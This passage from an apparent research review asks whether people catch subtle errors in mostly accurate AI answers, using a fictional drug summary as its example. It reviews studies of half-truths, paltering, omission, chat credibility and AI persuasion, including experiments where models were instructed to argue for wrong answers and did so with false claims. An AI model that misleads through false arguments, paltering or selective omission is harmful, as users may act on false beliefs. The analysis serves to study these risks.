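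Fazio, Dolan and Marsh found the opposite in 2014, with people learning more errors from lists than from coherent stories. Pantazi and colleagues point out that those participants had only a vague warning that some information might be wrong. A list may help people remember a label together with its statement, but it can also help them remember the statement itself, so without labels they might remember more errors. AI answers don't label their false claims, so there is no good reason to assume that bullet points would protect readers from them.

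The crime reports more closely resemble an answer that repeats an error to correct it. If an assistant writes that an early press release wrongly put nausea at 2%, a reader may later remember the figure and forget that it was wrong. The crime reports do not directly test Version A, because readers of A do not know which figure is wrong.

### Coherence and the story model

Coherence is how well the parts of an account fit together, which is different from how easy the account is to read. Version D of the Velorin summary is easy to read but incoherent, because it says everyone was cured and also reports deaths. A statistical appendix can be coherent and still be very hard to read. Schwarz and colleagues note that coherent stories are also easier to process, so coherence and ease of reading are easy to confuse unless an experiment varies one and holds the other constant.

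Pennington and Hastie studied coherence in their work on jury verdicts. In their story model, jurors arrange the evidence into a story about what happened and why, instead of adding it up piece by piece. They fill in missing parts from their general knowledge and choose the verdict that fits the story best. As a result, the arrangement of the evidence can affect the verdict even when the evidence stays the same.

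Schwarz and colleagues describe experiments in which Pennington and Hastie had volunteers read trial evidence and give verdicts. Some volunteers read the evidence grouped by topic, such as motive. Others read the same evidence as witnesses' narratives, which were more like a story. Volunteers tended to believe the witnesses more when the evidence formed a coherent story.

The story model explains Version B well, in which the sponsor appears to change the main outcome before it reviews the interim data. In the true order, the events suggest a story in which the sponsor looked at the results, did not like them and so chose another measure. Version B suggests a more innocent story, in which the sponsor settled on a measure and then looked at the data. Both stories are coherent, so a reader of B finds no contradiction that would prompt them to check. However, the jury experiments did not test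 this exact mistake, because they changed how people grouped the evidence without suggesting a false order of events.

The likely problem with Version C, which leaves out the deaths, is also that readers fill in missing parts. Schwarz and colleagues describe an experiment in which Maryanne Garry and colleagues showed people a video of a woman making a sandwich, with some steps missing. People later confidently remembered steps they had never seen. A reader of C may likewise add that a drug that eases the symptoms of heart failure also saves lives. But while everyone knows how to make a sandwich, only readers who already expect heart failure drugs to prolong life could fill in that ending.

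## Studies of half-truths and misleading true statements

People exploit this habit of filling in what is missing to mislead each other. A car seller can mention only the car's good points, and someone making an insurance claim can add one false injury to an accurate account. Research on such messages shows that a true statement can mislead people about as well as a lie. The evidence is weaker for the popular idea that mixing a falsehood with truth makes it more believable.

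### The half-truth effect

Tennyson wrote in an 1864 poem that "a lie which is part a truth is a harder matter to fight" than an outright lie. *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* (Barchetti, Neybert and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this idea in which the order of the true and false parts matters.

The researchers first asked 383 students to rate 61 statements about sustainability and genetically modified crops. They kept the statements that students correctly recognised as true or false and that liberals and conservatives rated similarly. They then joined pairs of statements with "therefore" to make short social media posts. One post followed the true statement that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses with the false conclusion "therefore sustainability is about choosing the environment over people".

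In the first experiment, 287 people each read one post online and rated how truthful and honest it was, from 1 to 7. They then saw the post again with a correction in red, answered some questions about themselves and rated the original post a second time.

| Statements in the post | First rating | Rating after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| True, therefore true | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| True, therefore false | 5.0 | 4.6 |
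| False, therefore true | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| False, therefore false | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Posts with one true and one false statement scored 0.9 points higher when the true one came first. When a post opened with a false statement, ending it with a true one made almost no difference to its score. Barchetti and colleagues suggest that a true opening makes the writer seem credible and puts readers in a mood to agree, while a false opening makes them doubt whatever follows. They did not measure credibility or mood, so this explanation is a guess.

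A false conclusion after a true opening lowered the rating by only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the results are compatible with anything from no drop to a drop of about 0.8 points, so they do not prove that readers overlooked the false conclusion.

The second experiment used posts about genetically modified crops and had 425 participants. It also measured "bullshit receptivity", which is how profound people find meaningless sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". When participants first read the posts, only those who were unimpressed by such sentences showed the half-truth effect. Their ratings averaged 3.3 and 3.1 for posts that began with a true statement, and 2.2 and 2.4 for posts that began with a false one. Everyone else rated all four kinds of post about equally.

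This pattern makes sense if a false opening warns only those readers who stop to evaluate it. But even these readers rated the posts with a true opening below the middle of the scale, so they were less doubtful of those posts but not convinced by them. The paper's table of results also repeats the group sizes from the first experiment, which add up to 287 instead of 425, so it is unclear how many people each average represents.

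Neither experiment shows that a true statement makes a false one more believable. Participants rated the whole post, never the false statement alone. Reversing the order of "A, therefore B" also changed which statement was offered as the reason for the other. Even the posts with two true statements were bad arguments, since the second statement did not follow from the first.

The materials also limit what can be concluded from the effect about embedded errors. Barchetti and colleagues deliberately chose falsehoods that people could recognise, so they are more like "Velorin cured every patient" than the wrong nausea figure in Version A. A summary might lose the reader's trust at once if it opened with the universal cure, but keep some if the claim came at the end. But a reader who cannot tell that the 2% figure is wrong gets no warning from it, wherever it appears.

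### Paltering in negotiations

Unlike a half-truth, paltering misleads using only true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course. Of these, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 57% said they let a mistaken belief go uncorrected that often, but only 21% said they stated something false that often.

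The executives were also more likely to consider their own paltering honest (32%) than their outright lies (5%). In an earlier survey of 65 executives, reported in a working paper with the same title (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014), 80% called their paltering honest. The later survey may have made paltering look worse by listing it with lying as one of three ways to "mislead" someone.

#### How well it works

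In a face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the owner of land worth much more to a commercial developer than to a housebuilder. The buyers, who worked for the researchers, all planned a commercial development. When the students asked about these plans, some buyers told the truth and others lied. The rest paltered, which means they tried to mislead the students with true statements, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

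| Buyer's answer | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Lowest price the seller would accept | Trust in the buyer before learning the truth (1–7) | Honesty rating after learning the truth (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 4.67 | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 5.05 | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 4.82 | 2.32 |

Paltering misled almost as many sellers as lying did, and there was no sign that it made them more suspicious. This is strong evidence that a message can give people a false belief without containing a false statement. However, each group had only about 27 sellers, too few to show that paltering and lying work equally well.

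The palter was also easier to believe because the sellers already knew that the buyer's firm built housing, and it confirmed what they expected. Version C of the Velorin summary, which leaves out the deaths, would likewise be easier to believe for readers who already assume that heart failure drugs prolong life.

Paltering was less profitable when real participants played both sides. Rogers and colleagues told buyers either to palter or to be honest, then had 98 pairs negotiate over land in an online chat. Among pairs that reached a deal, buyers told to palter made $1.6 million more in the simulation. But 15% of their negotiations failed, compared with 2% for buyers told to be honest. With failed negotiations included, the two groups' average profits were nearly the same ($10.6 million and $10.5 million).

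This comparison may underestimate the effect of paltering, because only 51% of the buyers who were told to be honest revealed their plans, and 20% paltered anyway.

#### How speakers and victims judge it

After the chat, the sellers learned that the buyers had expected to be able to develop the land commercially. Sellers whose buyers had been told to palter rated the buyers' honesty at 2.8 out of 7, while those buyers rated their own at 5.0. Ratings also differed by role in a survey about a used car with hidden engine trouble. People who imagined being the seller rated a palter at 3.4 out of 7 for ethics, compared with 2.5 from people who imagined being the buyer.

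Rogers and colleagues suggest that speakers focus on whether their words were true, while the people they mislead focus on the impression those words gave. An evaluator who only counts an AI assistant's true claims therefore judges the answer as a speaker would. That evaluator would find no fault with Version C, even though it could mislead a patient into taking Velorin in the hope of living longer.

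In another survey about a used car, people rated their own imagined palter as less ethical if the buyer had asked directly about the engine (2.7) than if the buyer had not (3.4). By this standard, leaving out the deaths is worse if the user asked whether Velorin saves lives than if they asked for a general summary. But the standard is harder to apply to an assistant than to a car seller, because paltering requires an intention to mislead.

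### Lies inside mostly true accounts

Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, studied accounts that mixed outright lies with true details. Each of their 1,042 participants wrote a truthful account of a personal experience, such as a car accident or a job interview, and a version that included lies to gain some advantage. One participant described a collision at a junction and falsely added that their mother's leg had been badly hurt, to inflate the damages.

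Participants then copied out the parts they had invented. On average, they identified about five lies, which accounted for roughly a third of the words. They based 46% of these lies on their own past experiences, which may explain why the false parts read like memories.

Loconte and Kleinberg trained several programs to distinguish the truthful accounts from those containing lies. The best, a version of the language model Llama 3, was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged 73% of the accounts with lies, but also 45% of the truthful ones. In signal detection theory, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.7, less than half the 1.5 used earlier for the ideal checker.

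They also tested a program from an earlier study, trained on lies about opinions, past events and future plans. Its results were much worse on the new accounts:

| Measure | Original tests | Mostly true accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 79% | 56% |
| Share of deceptive accounts flagged | 78% | 35% |
| Share of truthful accounts wrongly flagged | 19% | 24% |

Loconte and Kleinberg attribute the drop to the true details around the lies. Programs of this kind often do badly on any unfamiliar text, but the researchers argue that unfamiliarity would also have made the program worse at recognising truthful accounts, and its accuracy on those barely fell. This argument is not conclusive, because a program that finds none of the signs of lying it has learned may label most texts truthful and so still get most of the truthful ones right.

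Comparisons within the new accounts avoid this problem, and they show the same pattern. Among the accounts with lies, the ones the Llama program caught contained 5.3 lies on average, and the ones it missed contained 4.4. The difference is small, so the number of lies explains only a little of the program's success. A better test, which Loconte and Kleinberg recommend for future work, would have the same people write truthful, partly false and wholly false versions of each event.

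These programs look for differences in how people write when they lie, such as using more words about memory. They do not check whether the mother really hurt her leg, so their results are little help in judging how easily someone could find an assistant's errors by looking up its claims. The results do suggest that style is a poor guide to whether a text is true, even when a third of it is false and the writer knows it.

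### Misleading news on Facebook

Laboratory studies show how a message affects its readers, but the harm it does also depends on how many people see it. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined effect and reach for news about COVID-19 vaccines. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes their method.

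The researchers first showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how these changed their intention to get vaccinated. The more strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful, the more it lowered that intention. They used these results, together with ratings from members of the public and language-processing software, to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed Facebook links. Finally, they combined each prediction with the number of people who had viewed the link.

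The total effect of a type of content is roughly its number of views multiplied by its average effect per view. Suppose the fabricated Version D persuades 10% of its readers to ask for Velorin, while Version C persuades 2%. If 1,000 people read D and 100,000 read C, D persuades 100 people and C persuades 2,000.

The vaccine stories followed this pattern. Falsehoods flagged by fact-checkers did more harm per view, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, gave the totals in its news story on the study. Flagged content lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged vaccine-sceptical content lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

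The most viewed story reported that a doctor had died two weeks after getting the vaccine. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged falsehoods combined. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was responsible, which is a narrative distortion through implied cause. When millions of people get a vaccine, some will die within two weeks for unrelated reasons.

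The study shows that subtle distortions can do more damage in total than blatant falsehoods if they are far more common, even though the falsehoods were more persuasive per view. The same could be true of an AI assistant that rarely invents a cure but often leaves out an important result.

#### How solid is the estimate?

The 46-fold figure compares effects on people's intention to get vaccinated, not the number of people with false beliefs, so its meaning depends on what counts as harm. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, the account from Watts's university, describes the unflagged content as factual and gives the example of an article about a healthy young person who died after vaccination. Such an article could make readers overestimate the risk, or it could tell them about a real risk they had not known of. Either could lower their intention to get vaccinated.

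The size of the effects is also uncertain. The American Psychological Association reviewed other experiments in its consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* and found that misinformation has only a small average effect on intentions. Small errors in the effect per view can add up over billions of views. If the researchers overestimated the effect of both kinds of content by the same proportion, the ratio of 46 would stay the same, but their exploratory estimate that up to 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated would be too high.

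The study covered only links to web pages, so its ratio leaves out falsehoods that people posted directly as text, photos or videos. If those posts contained more outright falsehoods than the links did, the true ratio is lower.

### Agreeing on what a true text implies

Accurate news can also mislead when someone uses it to support a false story. For example, a person could share a correct article about nausea among Velorin patients as proof that the sponsor is hiding a deadly side effect. A fact-checker who read only the article would find no errors. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) calls it an open question whether to identify misinformation by individual claims or by the wider narratives they form.

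If researchers choose narratives, they need people, known as coders, to decide what each text implies. Two coders might disagree about whether Version C suggests that Velorin prolongs life. High agreement between them can also be deceptive if misleading texts are rare. Suppose that two coders each label 10% of texts as misleading, entirely at random. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the texts. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

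kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If the coders agreed on 91% of the texts, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or only 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Coding is easier when the coders know the truth and look for a single implication. In the online land negotiations, two research assistants recorded whether the buyer in each chat had lied, paltered or told the truth about the plan for the land. On the 50 chats that both read, their reliability score was 0.99 out of 1. Coders of an ordinary news article would first have to agree on which of its many possible implications matter.

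Writers' own labels are also not fully reliable for identifying which parts of a text are deceptive. Loconte and Kleinberg describe an earlier study by Markowitz in which people wrote about their friends, either truthfully or deceptively, and then marked the deceptive parts. The marked parts made up 37% of the deceptive texts, but also 29% of the supposedly truthful ones. Some writers may have lied despite being told to be truthful, while others may have counted exaggeration or politeness as deception.

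Researchers can avoid much of this disagreement by asking readers what they believe, but they also need to know what readers would have believed anyway. In the online negotiations, 83% of sellers whose buyers were told to palter wrongly expected a housing development. So did 38% of sellers whose buyers were told to be honest, partly because some of those buyers paltered or lied. The instruction to palter therefore raised the share of misled sellers by 45 percentage points. Likewise, to measure the harm from Version C, researchers would have to take the share of its readers who believe that Velorin prolongs life and subtract the share who still believe it after reading the full record.

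## Experiments in which people check AI answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, ran the closest test so far of whether readers miss small errors more often than outlandish ones. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and had GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, write three answers to each. One answer was correct, one contained a subtle fabrication (a "minor hallucination"), and one contained a fabrication meant to be easier to notice (a "major" one). In one case, the correct answer gave a colour as white, the minor version said pale violet, and the major version said neon green and added that space agencies closely guarded this secret.

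Each of the 419 participants read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Answer | Rating without warning | Rating with warning | Errors noticed without warning | Errors noticed with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
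| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Minor error | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Major error | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The researchers counted an error as noticed if the participant rated the answer 1 or 2. By that measure, participants noticed major errors almost twice as often as minor ones. This supports the common view that subtle errors are harder to catch.

However, the measure probably overcounts the minor errors people missed. A rating of 4 meant "somewhat accurate", which fairly describes an answer with one small mistake. Someone who spotted the wrong nausea figure in Version A of the Velorin summary could reasonably give it a 4, since the other eleven claims are true. Asking participants to mark the false words would have avoided this problem.

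The experiment varied the size of the error but did not separately vary the amount of truth around it, so it is similar to comparing Version A with Version D, which claims that Velorin cured everyone. The major errors were also less plausible than the minor ones, and they often came with extra false statements and an alarming tone. When the researchers asked participants why they had judged answers to be hallucinations, 71% cited claims they could not verify, 58% cited logical errors and 58% cited a lack of common sense. The last reason may well apply to the claim about neon green, but it does not apply to a nausea rate of 2%.

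Two thirds of the answers in this experiment were wrong. Errors are rarer in everyday use, so people would probably miss a larger share of them there.

The warning lowered the ratings of answers with errors but not those of correct answers, so people became a little better at telling them apart. It had no significant effect on whether people said they would "like" or share an answer. Jalbert and colleagues' warnings about obscure trivia had only made people more sceptical of everything. Participants in this experiment may have known more about the subjects, and Nahar and colleagues point out that motivation to find errors helps little without relevant knowledge.

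### Search results

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking up information helps readers who lack the relevant knowledge. They used the same three kinds of answer, but from the newer models GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. They divided 560 participants into three groups. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and the third had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of the results.

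| Answer | No search | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated answers with minor errors only 0.32 points below correct ones, compared with 0.69 points without a warning in the earlier experiment. The newer models may have written more convincing errors, but the researchers had also changed the models' instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

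Search results roughly doubled the gap, to 0.62 points when the researchers supplied them and 0.74 when participants searched for themselves. Answers with minor errors still scored above the midpoint of 3, even though about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer. Some participants may have overlooked the contradiction, and others may have noticed it but still considered the answer mostly accurate.

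Participants were also least confident in their ratings of answers with minor errors. Those who enjoy demanding mental work gave lower ratings to answers with major errors but not to those with minor ones, possibly because thinking harder can expose an absurd claim but not a believable figure that is wrong.

Participants who saw search results rated the assistant's overall quality at about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.6 among those who did not, so companies may be reluctant to offer this kind of help.

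### Chat, voice and encyclopedia text

The same text can seem more or less credible depending on how people receive it. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,222 people were given short general knowledge texts. Some watched a chatbot type out the text, some heard a voice assistant read it and some read it as an encyclopedia entry. Half of the texts were accurate, and the others contained several factual errors or contradictions among correct statements.

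In both experiments, people who heard the voice assistant were worse at telling accurate texts from inaccurate ones than people who read the encyclopedia entry. Chat readers did significantly worse than encyclopedia readers in the second experiment (p = 0.03) but not in the first (p = 0.21), so the evidence on chat is weaker. Labelling the sources as ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia, rather than leaving out the brand names, made no difference in the second experiment.

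Participants in the second experiment found the chat and encyclopedia versions about equally easy to process, so ease of reading cannot explain the disadvantage of chat. Chat readers felt more strongly that they were interacting with an intelligent being. Anderl and colleagues suggest that people apply the rules of human conversation to a chatbot and so assume that it is trying to be truthful. But their participants only watched a recording, so the experiments may not capture the full effect of a real conversation.

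*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* reports that false health texts seemed more credible when presented as a conversation with a language model than as an online article. Presenting them as a discussion forum had a similar effect, so the conversational format may matter more than the use of AI.

### Explanations and sources

Assistants almost always add reasons and details to their answers. These could help readers spot a mistake, but could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

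In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured how well people could judge a model's answers from its standard explanations. If people's confidence matches the model's accuracy, about 70% of the answers in which they are 70% confident should be right. On multiple-choice questions, participants were often much more confident than the model's accuracy justified. The model's own confidence scores were closer to its accuracy, so the explanations did not convey how likely the answers were to be wrong.

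Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of including an explanation. They asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta gave the wrong answer half of the time. Its responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

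| Theta's response | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 32% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

The first two rows come close to testing embedding, because the wrong answer stayed the same while the text around it changed. Adding an explanation raised the share of people who accepted a wrong answer from 78% to 83%, but it also raised the share who accepted a right answer from 67% to 78%. The explanations therefore made people more trusting in general, with no sign that they made wrong answers in particular harder to spot.

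The experiment did not cleanly test the effect of surrounding true statements, because ChatGPT wrote some of the explanations to defend wrong answers, and those explanations could contain further errors. The researchers also chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so many participants would have been wrong even without Theta.

Whether an explanation does more good than harm depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Compared with sources alone, explanations alone increased participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when Theta was right and reduced it by 14.6 points when Theta was wrong. If p is the share of Theta's answers that are wrong, explanations give the better overall result when

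4.8(1 − p) > 14.6p,

which means when p is below about 25%. If Theta were wrong only 2% of the time, participants would answer about 77% of the questions correctly with explanations and 73% with sources. They would do better overall, even though they would catch fewer of the errors.

#### Contradictions

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers did not create the contradictions on purpose, so other differences between the questions may explain part of this gap.

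These results suggest that a contradiction is a useful clue that readers often miss. The same may be true of the conflict between the universal cure and the deaths in Version D. A blatant fabrication may be easier to catch than an embedded error but still fool many people.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, showed 24 people 15 answers to critical thinking questions. In seven of the answers, they kept the sound reasoning but changed the final conclusion to a wrong one. Participants rejected an estimated 25% of the short wrong answers, 54% of the medium-length ones and 31% of the long ones.

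It is too early to conclude that medium-length answers are safest, because the three lengths shared only seven wrong answers and the researchers did not vary length independently of the questions. The 95% confidence interval for the medium-length answers runs from 36% to 71%. No one saw the wrong conclusions without the reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether the sound steps made those conclusions harder to recognize as wrong.

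#### Sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources worked better than explanations. The links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, at least when the answers came without an explanation. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they did not. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be due to who clicked and on which questions.

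These sources were real and mostly accurate, but an assistant may cite sources that do not support its claims. Participants also spent longer on a question when they clicked, averaging 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1 minutes when they did not.

#### Persuasive explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people short profiles and asked them to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

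The explanations did not make people's decisions significantly more accurate. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and a further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. That analysis was unplanned, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

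Marusich and colleagues call these explanations "narratives" because they are written in prose. The explanations do not describe a sequence of events, so we cannot tell from the results whether readers would notice the false order in Version B.

### A record of good answers

An assistant's earlier answers may also affect how carefully people check later ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an adviser before answering those five again. The adviser was usually an AI model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer even if it was false.

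In the third experiment, the AI was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all four. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The fifth conversation was about the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

| AI's record in the first four conversations | Switched to the wrong answer, with feedback | Switched to the wrong answer, without feedback |
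|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When participants got feedback, they were about three times as likely to give up a correct answer on the advice of an AI with a perfect record as on the advice of one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the AI's record made no clear difference. The rates were 38% for the AI with a perfect record and 48% for the one that had always been wrong, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

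This is the best evidence among these studies that true statements can help a later false one to be believed. It also suggests that people need to know the earlier statements were true for this to happen. If the same applies within a single answer, the true claims in Version A would make a reader less wary mainly if the reader recognised them as true.

People may not need to see a good record to trust an assistant. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, when the AI had no record, it persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it. By the fifth conversation, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. Participants seemed to trust the AI from the start and to lose that trust when feedback showed them its errors. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that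 had been right four times (89% and 90%).

Participants' own knowledge offered some protection. Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments in which the AI's record could not affect the comparison. When people were only 50% confident in their original answer, the AI could persuade them of a false answer about as easily as a true one. When they were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more successful when it argued for the truth. People often ask assistants about subjects they don't know well, where they have less of this protection.

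#### Arguments around an answer

The third experiment also compared full conversations with a single message that stated the AI's answer without giving reasons. The AI persuaded 42% of participants in conversation and 17% with the single message. The AI's arguments therefore made a wrong answer much more convincing. Across the four experiments, AI models made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they had to argue for a wrong answer.

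The models also sometimes made mistakes when arguing for a correct answer. In the fourth experiment, they did so in about 5% of such conversations, usually by getting one detail wrong in an otherwise correct argument. Several of these conversations were about whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. The model put the height of Mount Everest at this scale at about 0.15 mm instead of about 0.04 mm. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for a correct answer, and these were more often complete inventions, such as the claim that Everest is less than a mile tall. The researchers did not measure how many participants noticed either kind of error.

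#### Errors that users can see

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people work on diagrams with an AI tool that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less. This fits the finding that people adjust their trust when they learn about mistakes, although the experiment measured how much people used the tool, not how many errors they caught.

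The researchers also expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. People may therefore be less wary of an assistant after an obvious mistake than one would expect.

### Displays of verified claims

An assistant could also show readers how much evidence supports its answer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (*Beyond "Made with AI"*, 2026) tested a display that listed sources and counted verified claims, for example "5/5". They asked 81 people to rate three short texts about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The false texts included inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China.

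| Display | Rating of true texts | Rating of false texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 6.28 |
| "Made with AI" label | 6.70 | 5.04 |
| Count of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 |

The display had a large effect, but the researchers had made sure that it was always right. They also used 200 AI answers to test a program meant to produce such scores automatically. It gave a randomly chosen correct answer a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one only 53.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.535). Guessing would give 50%, so a reader who trusted the program's scores would often be misled.

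The experiment also did not separate the effect of the display type from the effect of the text's subject. For people who saw no display, every true text was about quantum computing and every false one was about silk or matcha. They may have rated the false texts higher because those subjects seemed more familiar. Because of this problem and the small sample of 81 participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

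The false texts in this experiment got the lowest possible evidence score, but an accurate display for Version A, whose error is embedded among true claims, would show that 11 of its 12 claims were verified. Readers might then trust the whole summary unless the display also marked the nausea figure as wrong.

### Size, plausibility or surrounding truth

The experiments differ in whether they can test the effect of an error's size, its plausibility or the true claims around it.

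| Study | What the researchers varied | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues (2024) and Nahar and colleagues (2025) | Size of the error, together with its plausibility | Shows that size and plausibility matter together, but cannot separate them |
| Anderl and colleagues | Chat, voice or encyclopedia format | None of the three, because the errors and the surrounding text stayed the same |
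| Friedman and colleagues | Length of the answer | None of the three, because the questions differed between lengths |
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues | Whether an explanation came with the answer | The effect of surrounding text, but not of its truth |
| Jones and colleagues | Whether earlier answers were true | The effect of truth in earlier answers, separately from size and plausibility |
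| Anthis and colleagues | How often the tool made errors | The effect of past errors on use, but not on detection |
| Zhang and colleagues | Labels and evidence displays | None of the three |

Nahar and colleagues' results could have come entirely from the major errors being larger and less believable, so they don't show that surrounding truth has any effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues kept the wrong answer fixed and found that adding an explanation made people somewhat more likely to accept it, but the explanation was not necessarily true. Jones and colleagues varied how much was true, which had a large effect when people got feedback, but the true statements came in earlier conversations. None of these experiments placed the same false claim among different numbers of true ones within a single answer.

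## Persuasion experiments: number of claims and their accuracy

Persuasion researchers have counted and fact-checked the claims in tens of thousands of conversations between people and AI models. Their results show how people respond when a model makes many claims, some of them false, and what changes when the model has to make only accurate ones. These researchers did not place the same false claim among different numbers of true ones either.

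### How the experiments work

Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, such as a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. They then chat with a model told to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group rates the statement without the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If people who talked to the model average 60 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 10 points.

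Afterwards, the researchers use other models to list the checkable claims in each conversation, look them up online and score their accuracy. The number of checkable claims in a conversation is its claim density.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three persuasion experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models made 466,769 checkable claims. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100, and 81% did.

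Two professional fact-checkers also assessed 198 of the messages. Their accuracy scores correlated with the automatic ones at 0.84, and their claim counts did so at 0.87. This is good agreement, but all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the automatic scores may be less reliable for other models.

Checking claims one at a time also misses narrative distortion, so Versions B and C of the Velorin summary would both count as 100% accurate.

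### Claim density

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave the models one of eight prompts. A basic prompt told them only to be as persuasive as possible, while others suggested a strategy such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. The most effective prompt told them to present lots of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt.

Prompts that led to more claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers randomly assigned prompts rather than numbers of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence can also change a model's tone and arguments. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on this research, describes a more direct test, in which a model became substantially less persuasive when its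 prompt ruled out factual claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. One condition limited how much the models could say by making them write messages about as short as the debaters' and at about the same speed. In another, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said in their place.

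| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | – |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | About 12 | −4.2 points |
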